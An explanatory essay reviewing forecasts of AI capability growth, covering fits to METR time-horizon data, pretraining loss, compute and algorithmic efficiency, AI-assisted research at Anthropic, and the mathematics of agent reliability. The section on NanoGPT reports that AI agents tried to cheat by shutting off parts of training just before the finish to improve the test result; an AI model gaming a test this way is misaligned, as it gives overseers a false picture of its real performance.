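Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizon estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their formula is h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂), where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how fast the curve rises and when. METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

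We can test this curve against later models. At the inflection point σ equals one half, so the ceiling is twice the curve's value on that date. The inflection comes two months before the release of GPT-5, whose horizon METR had estimated at 137 minutes. The curve's typical error is only about five minutes, so its value at the inflection can hardly exceed about 140 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 4.7 hours at most.

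Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the fit. METR's first estimate for it, on the original tasks, was 4 hours 49 minutes, slightly above the ceiling but with a wide margin of error. METR's revised tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview about 16. Opus 4.6's interval extends down to five hours, but the two results together are strong evidence that the simple logistic curve was wrong. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) used METR's data as of October 2026 and found a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. METR's own figure in January was 131 days.

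The curve went wrong largely because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimizes squared errors in the horizon's logarithm. Suppose a curve predicts 8 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4 minutes, and 150 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes. The GPT-5 error is larger in minutes (13 against 4), but the other error is larger in logarithms, because that prediction is double the model's horizon and the GPT-5 prediction is only about 9% too high.

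| How the fit counts errors | Penalty for 8 minutes instead of 4 | Penalty for 150 minutes instead of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw minutes, squared | 16 | 169 |
| Base-2 logarithms, squared | 1 | 0.017 |

In a fit to raw minutes, the 9% miss on GPT-5 counts ten times as much as the twofold miss on the older model, but in a fit to logarithms, the twofold miss counts almost 60 times as much as the 9% miss. GPT-2 hardly affects a fit to raw minutes. A curve could put GPT-2's two-second horizon 100 times too high, and that error would count less than missing GPT-5 by four minutes.

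The logistic fit therefore depends mostly on models from the last year or so of the data. Growth in raw minutes looks fairly straight over such a short period, and so does a logistic curve around its inflection point, which the fit placed in that period. Someone who cares about absolute hours might still want this weighting. But METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, with intervals that span a factor of about four for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a fit to the logarithm of the horizon suits them much better.

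Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR never tried to minimize that quantity. They also acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They consider continued exponential growth plausible too, and present levelling off as an alternative that deserves equal attention.

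### Why early results cannot fix a ceiling

Evidence against one ceiling doesn't rule out a higher one. Suppose the time horizons of two technologies follow logistic curves. Both start at 3.75 minutes and at first double about every six months, but one has a ceiling of 40 hours and the other a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

| Ceiling | Start | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
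| 40 hours | 3.75 minutes | 59 minutes | 3.6 hours | 11.4 hours | 24.6 hours | 34.6 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 3.75 minutes | 60 minutes | 4.0 hours | 15.7 hours | 60 hours | 204 hours |

After three years the curves differ by 9%, although one's ceiling is 25 times as high as the other's. After six years they differ by a factor of six.

A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by a fraction roughly equal to its current height divided by its ceiling. The shortfall is about 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at the inflection point. METR's estimate for a single model can easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so one model's result could miss the bend even at the inflection point. Several models in a row below the trend would reveal it sooner. But a few estimates that are too low at the end of the record can also make the fitted curve show an inflection point that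 isn't there.

### Growth as a product of S-curves

The better part of Ge and colleagues' argument does not depend on the simple fit. They treat the time horizon as the work of two technologies, the base model that comes out of pre-training and the reasoning that developers add afterwards:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each technology follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning needs a strong base model and greatly increases what that model can do.

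They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx), where x is time. Each time a component levels off, growth continues at a lower rate. Once the last component passes its inflection point, the product can grow no more than fourfold.

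With three equal components, for example, a horizon that doubled every four months at first would double every six months after one component levelled off and every twelve months after two had, and it would stop growing after all three had. A forecaster who saw only the first stage would take the growth for a plain exponential. Keeping the four-month pace would require a new component each time an old one levelled off.

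As it stands, the theorem does not match METR's record. Logistic curves and their products only bend downwards on a logarithmic chart, but METR's doubling time has shortened, so its trend bends upwards. The two-part model avoids this problem because its reasoning term starts with o1 in September 2024, and a new component that arrives partway through can speed up growth.

Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part model and estimated inflection points of November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The fitted model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's November update is evidence against a general levelling-off, because some capabilities were still growing exponentially on its harder tasks.

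Even so, a smooth exponential can consist of separate advances, each of which runs out. This is compatible with Epoch's finding, since both studies attribute the gains after 2024 to reasoning models. It also means forecasters have to estimate when the next large advance will arrive, because continued growth depends on it. Fitting a curve can't provide that estimate, which Ge and colleagues say requires knowledge of the field.

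### Perplexity, a measure from before the exam

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published data relevant to the base-model half of this account. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text held back from its training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower is better. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric-average probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

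GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects more abilities of that importance to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the later pace, but would take almost three years at the earlier one. thezvi points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

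That long flat stretch supports Ge and colleagues' view that base models had stopped contributing much and that progress was coming mainly from reasoning. The fall in 2026 is evidence that base models had not levelled off for good. Pachocki attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power.

The change of pace is large, but OpenAI measured it on a single data set drawn from its own code, and thezvi notes that little data was held back. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect comparisons across that change but would not explain a fall that began in 2026. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens and got 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so companies can be compared directly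 when they use the same data and tokens.

Progress in perplexity is also hard to scale. No model can predict text perfectly, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and Pachocki says nobody knows where it is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, but 58% if it is 0.65. The curve must flatten near the floor, where Pachocki expects small gains to bring larger leaps in ability. Time horizons have no such limit in principle, so their curve could steepen while the perplexity curve flattens for the same models.

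Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* give Kaplan's figures, which show OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

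| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's scale, while log-perplexity hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o1 and o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that low loss guarantees a minimum level of capability but doesn't set a maximum. Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game a limit on loss, and that it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

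Pachocki had already listed the measure's omission of reasoning as a weakness, so the two disagree mainly about what to limit. Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on Anthropic's overall measure of capability.

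## Evidence on causes: computing power, better methods and AI-assisted research

A growth trend lasts only as long as its causes, and the causes of AI progress have different limits. Companies can add computing power only as fast as they can pay for chips and build data centres. Better methods get more out of the same chips, as long as researchers keep finding them. Reinforcement learning provided a new way to use computing power, but part of its effect may be one-off. Researchers now also use AI models to help build the next ones, which could speed up further progress.

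### Computing power and better methods

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Up to GPT-4, it grew roughly a hundredfold from each main GPT model to the next. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that pattern, which implies about 10^25 for GPT-4. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5.

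One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 operations would have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. A hundredfold step every two years requires ten times more capacity each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. A step every three years might be feasible, but it would still require about five times more capacity each year. Transformer reports that the other reason was that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance.

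Anthropic's figures for 2026 support the same conclusion. According to IT之家's summary of Jared Kaplan's December post, most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. So three years after GPT-4, a leading company could train strong models with at most about ten times GPT-4's compute. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to capability growth in recent years.

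Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so reaching a given level of capability takes a sixth of the compute it took a year earlier. Over three years, that is a 216-fold gain in efficiency. If compute also grew tenfold in that time, the combined effect was equivalent to about 2,160 times more compute. That is about 11 doublings, nearly eight of them from better methods. This calculation is rough because it compares one company's models with another's, but it agrees with Kaplan.

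Compute still matters because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A compute shortage would therefore also slow the discovery of better methods, perhaps after a delay.

### Did reinforcement learning give a one-off boost?

Much of the progress in 2024 and 2025 at both Anthropic and OpenAI came from improvements made after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

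Some forecasters expected this boost to fade, mainly because the share of training compute devoted to reinforcement learning can't keep rising so quickly. Suppose a company triples its total training compute every year and raises that share from 1% to 50% over two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 450-fold, or about 21-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, it grows only threefold a year. If every tenfold increase brings the same improvement, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning falls to a little over a third of what it was.

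According to a guess in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, reinforcement learning could keep scaling quickly for probably not much more than another year. The post adds that progress would also slow if, as Toby Ord believes, most of the recent gains came from letting models use more computing power on each answer. In its slowdown scenario, growth in the time horizon begins to slow in 2026 and returns to doubling every seven months in 2027. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than if they had doubled every seven months throughout.

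The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. If that had doubled every seven months, the best model would have reached about nine hours by May 2026, but METR estimated roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index also stayed close to its faster trend into August.

The arithmetic may still have been right, because pre-training began to improve again at the same time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi dates the change at OpenAI to GPT-5.3. The gains from reinforcement learning may have shrunk while gains from pre-training replaced them, as one would expect from Ge and colleagues' picture of overlapping S-curves. The forecasters' weak assumption was that no other source of progress would pick up. OpenAI credits automation with only part of its pre-training gains, according to The Free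 Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, though AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

### When progress feeds on itself

If better models make research faster, progress can accelerate, but new ideas may also get harder to find. One equation covers both effects:

g = g₀ × (s / d)^C

C is the capability gained so far, on a logarithmic scale, and g is the current yearly gain on that scale, which starts at g₀. Each unit of C makes research s times faster. It also makes the next advance d times harder, after allowing for the usual growth in staff and computing power. If s equals d, g stays at g₀ and growth is exponential. Growth is faster than exponential if s is larger than d, and slower if s is smaller.

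The table starts with a yearly gain of 1 and assumes that each unit of capability makes research 50% faster.

| Each unit of capability makes the next advance | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% harder | 1 | 1.25 | 1.65 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 50% harder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% harder | 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

In the second year the first two rows differ by only 25%, which would be hard to detect with measurements as noisy as METR's. Trends up to 2024 also contain almost no information about s, because models did little for AI research until recently.

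### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether this feedback has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the study, ending on 29 October. Its data, according to a list quoted by thezvi, included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and the amount of code employees wrote. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

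Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate relies partly on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, which did not include the newest models.

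METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested months earlier that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in compute might explain the best new result, and METR's finding counts against that. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure, then without it Anthropic would now be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

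Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

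There are still two reasons to give that judgement some weight. METR had expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely, so the judgement did not simply confirm what it expected. METR also went further than Anthropic on a related question. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had not believed.

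### Catching up, or spending more

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models.

That drop is what one would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, points out that progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in speed only once at each company. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Progress in the industry's best model did not double in speed twice, as it would have if AI assistance had added a second doubling. Anthropic's speed-up might therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier.

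METR accepts that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the Sonnet models are some evidence against the catching-up explanation, because they were already gaining from post-training well before October 2025. So is METR's judgement, made after seeing the internal data, that most of the current speed-up is due to AI. If Anthropic was only catching up, its pace should now stay constant or fall back towards everyone else's, whereas strong feedback should make it keep rising. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased further, which favours feedback, but readers of the public version can't judge how strong those signs are.

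Model size may also explain some of the acceleration, because Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, and a larger model can score higher without any change in the pace of research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. A jump alone doesn't fit well, so some acceleration remains on this reading.

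The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute the speed-up to spending and other inputs. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data or experiments. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, answers that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. In the equation, a single round of hiring raises the pace only until harder problems offset the gain. But spending that kept growing faster every year could sustain a higher pace without help from AI. METR saw relevant headcount and compute figures, but outsiders mostly have to rely on its account of them.

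### How much help would AI have to give?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates in three steps how much faster researchers must have become if AI did double Anthropic's pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

1. **From overall progress to better methods.** Training compute did not speed up, so better methods had to supply all of the extra progress. If methods used to account for two-thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they accounted for half, three times as fast. Cotra widens this to between two and three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
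2. **From better methods to researchers' work.** Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Making methods improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. **Allowing for harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough final figure is ten times.

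In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model similarly estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. But according to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and they described individual speed rather than the company's.

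Other evidence suggests that such reports tend to be too high. In a survey dated May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier gaps between how much people thought AI helped and how much it did. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with this estimate.

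On Cotra's assumptions, if AI only doubled researchers' output, methods would improve 1.4 times as fast. Overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast if methods account for two-thirds of it, which is at the bottom of METR's range. A twofold speed-up would therefore require far more help from AI than Kwa's minimum, a substantial contribution from something else, or less dependence on experiments than Cotra assumes.

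### Models still struggle to invent methods on their own

METR tested how well AI agents do research without human help on NanoGPT, a public project in which people compete to train a small language model faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 impressed a reviewer, but the reviewer called most of the models' other changes mere parameter tweaking. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by shutting off parts of training just before the finish, which improved the test result but would have been useless in practice. METR concluded that agents working alone had barely advanced the project, which had taken an estimated $250,000 worth of human effort.

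This weak result is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because its researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. Someone with a good idea can save weeks by letting a model write the code and run the experiments, even if the model would never have had the idea itself. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI working without people can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. As long as that holds, the time people need to choose problems and judge results limits how much AI can speed up research. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part, and its NanoGPT test covered only older models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

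## The mathematics and testing of reliability

METR's headline figure is the task length at which a model fails half the time, which is far too often for most products. To judge how soon a capable model will become reliable, we need to know how its success rate changes with task length and how quickly its failures become rarer.

### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a job has ten steps and one wrong step ruins it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. In general, if each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the job succeeds with probability p^n. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer who has long built AI systems for companies, works through the ten-step case in a guest article for VentureBeat. The table adds a row for 95% and a column for 100 steps.

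| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A job with ten times as many steps needs one more nine of reliability at each step to keep the same overall success rate. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when success rises from 90% to 99%. A company that runs ten jobs a day, each with ten steps, would see about one failed job a day if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about one every 3.3 months at 99.99%.

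Compounding also magnifies small improvements. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% takes the 100-step job from almost never working to working more than a third of the time. Models can therefore seem to become capable of long tasks suddenly, even if their success rate per step improves gradually.

So far every mistake has been fatal. In practice, software can check a step and let the agent try again. If the check catches a share c of failed steps and the agent gets one more try at those, each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)cp. For p = 95% the results are:

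| Share of failures the check catches | Success per step | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.4% | 77% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 89% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

More retries add little unless the check is good. With a check that catches 80% of failures, unlimited retries would raise the ten-step figure only from 89% to 90%, because nearly all the remaining failures are ones the check missed. Mungel also recommends passing a job to a person once the retries run out, but this also helps only with detected errors. Programming has an advantage because its tests are easy to run and catch many errors.

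Retrying also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This was far from true of GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed another third. If it solves the remaining tasks half the time, a perfect check and unlimited retries would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 67%, whereas ten attempts would be enough for 99.9% if every task had a 50% chance. Mungel similarly argues that the failures of different steps aren't always independent, because infrastructure such as a login system can break many steps at once when it goes down.

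### The half-life model

Toby Ord extended this reasoning from separate steps to continuous time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord's model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of human working time, given that none has happened yet, is the same throughout a task. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each AI agent has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. If H is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

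S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the longest task the agent completes at some success rate q, set S(t) equal to q and take logarithms:

t = H × ln(1/q) / ln 2

Claude Mythos Preview has an H of roughly 16 hours, meaning it completes tasks of that length, about two days' work, half the time. By the formula, it would succeed 80% of the time on 5.2-hour tasks, 90% on 2.4-hour tasks, 99% on 14-minute tasks and 99.9% on 1.4-minute tasks.

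When failures are rare, ln(1/q) almost equals the failure rate, so allowing a tenth as many failures makes the horizon a tenth as long. To recover the original length, H has to grow tenfold, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. Each further nine of reliability therefore takes about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 23 months if it doubles every seven. The next table shows how long it would take to go from 50% reliability to a stricter standard at the same task length.

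| Required success rate | Doublings needed | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |
| 99.99% | 12.8 | 46 months | 89 months |

These delays apply to a fixed task, but in practice people give better models harder work. If the tasks they hand over double in length as often as the horizon does, the success rate they see stays the same, however fast the models improve. A user who complains every year that the latest model still fails a third of the time may be right, even if METR is also right that the horizon keeps doubling.

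The calculation also assumes that the horizons at every success rate grow together. METR found nearly equal doubling times at 50% and 80%, and Ord points out that this would be informative even if the hazard rate weren't constant. All the horizons grow by the same factor if and only if the hazard rate falls by that factor at every point in a task. If the horizons do grow together, models have been halving their hazard rate throughout the task about every seven months.

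### The march of nines

Karpathy described a similar pattern from experience. In the interview with Patel, he called the work between demo and product a "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work and a demo that works 90% of the time has only the first. He thought his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. The half-life model gives 23 months per nine when the doubling time is seven months. The agreement is probably luck, because driving is a different problem and Karpathy was unsure of the count.

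The march of nines can be exponential progress, though people often cite it as an argument against it. If each nine takes the same time, the failure rate falls tenfold in each period. The time horizon grows tenfold in that period, while someone waiting for a fixed job to become safe enough sees one more nine. People who track either measure could accept the same curve and still disagree about how long a nine takes and how many nines a job needs.

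Karpathy said that each nine takes the same amount of work, which may not mean the same amount of time. A developer who can put more people, chips or AI assistance into each successive nine will finish the later ones sooner. But an error that happens once in 10,000 attempts takes ten times as much testing to observe as one that happens once in 1,000, so later nines may take longer unless use of the product also grows.

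The number of nines also depends on the unit of measurement. Patel estimated that human drivers make one mistake in about 400,000 miles, which is 5.6 nines per mile or 4.6 nines per ten-mile trip.

### Hazard rates that fall as a task goes on

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's assumption by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for cases where risk changes over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

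The parameter λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and κ sets its shape. The hazard rate at time t is (κ/λ)(t/λ)^(κ−1). If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls over time, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. Newer models had better values of λ, but κ showed no clear relation to model size. For METR's human testers, κ was about 0.37. Ord accepted the correction within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he writes that an extra parameter would have improved the fit anyway, but that the consistency of the result across models was convincing. He puts κ at around 0.6 for most AI agents.

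In terms of the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate q is now

t = H × (ln(1/q) / ln 2)^(1/κ)

If κ is 0.6, an agent succeeds more often on very long tasks than under the half-life model. With a 16-hour horizon, it would complete a 64-hour task 20% of the time, compared with 6% under a constant hazard rate. But it succeeds less often on short tasks, which products depend on. The table also includes METR's logistic curve with a slope β of 0.6, roughly the average that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for its agents.

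| For a 50% horizon of 16 hours | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, κ = 0.9 | METR's logistic, β = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% horizon | 2.4 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.3 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% horizon | 1.4 minutes | 40 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 second |
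| Time per further nine, doubling every 3.6 months | 12 months | 13 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| Time per further nine, doubling every 7 months | 23 months | 26 months | 27 months | 39 months |

At 80%, the four curves' horizons differ by a factor of about two, but at 99% the longest is 17 times the shortest. Each nine now takes 3.3/κ doublings, or 5.5 when κ is 0.6, so the wait for each nine is two-thirds longer than in the half-life model.

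METR's published pairs of horizons offer a rough check.

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Constant hazard rate predicts | Weibull with κ = 0.6 predicts | κ that would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 0.48 |

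The half-life model is too optimistic for all three, and for Opus 4.5 by more than a factor of three. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 fits GPT-5 well but is too high for one of the other two and too low for the other. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower κ, closer to the human value, for this reason, and was puzzled when Hamilton's fit gave it one close to the other models'. Estimates for single models are noisy, and that alone may explain the discrepancy.

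This check is also weaker than it looks, because METR takes its 80% horizons from the fitted logistic curve instead of counting successes. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data with separate parameters for each task and estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

The raw results don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, but at very high success rates they differ by a factor of 10 and eventually 100. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at those rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has 228. Ord estimates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. He slightly favours the Weibull, but calls horizons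 at 99% "deeply uncertain".

The human results are a reason not to take the Weibull curve literally at high success rates. METR's testers had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. With κ at 0.37, the formula gives them a 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds, and people are plainly more reliable than that. METR (2026) lists among the measure's limitations that its testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Such failures on short tasks would lower κ without reflecting human ability.

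A hazard rate can fall for two reasons. An agent might become safer as it works, because it has understood the problem or learned to correct its mistakes. Or some tasks might be riskier than others. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk, 25.5% of attempts fail in the first hour. Even if no task becomes safer, only 4% of the remaining attempts fail in the fifth hour, because nearly all of them are on the safer tasks. Ord's original paper raised this possibility in a footnote, and GPT-5's split between tasks it always solves and tasks it always fails suggests that differences between tasks account for a good part of the effect.

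If an agent is much more reliable on some tasks than others, a company can find the tasks the agent nearly always gets right and sell it for those, long before its average over all tasks reaches 99%. This doesn't work if the risk of failure is spread evenly over every short task, because no group of them is safer than the rest.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

After METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph drawn at that level doesn't measure reliable performance. He pointed out that nobody had data at 95% or 99%, and that METR's tasks would still have plenty of room to measure progress at 80%. He is clearly right about the room at 80%, because with a 16-hour horizon at 50%, the logistic curve puts the 80% horizon at around three hours, well inside the range of METR's tasks.

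METR accepts much of this. It warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate tasks of that length. It also warns that some work, where errors are damaging and hard to spot, needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

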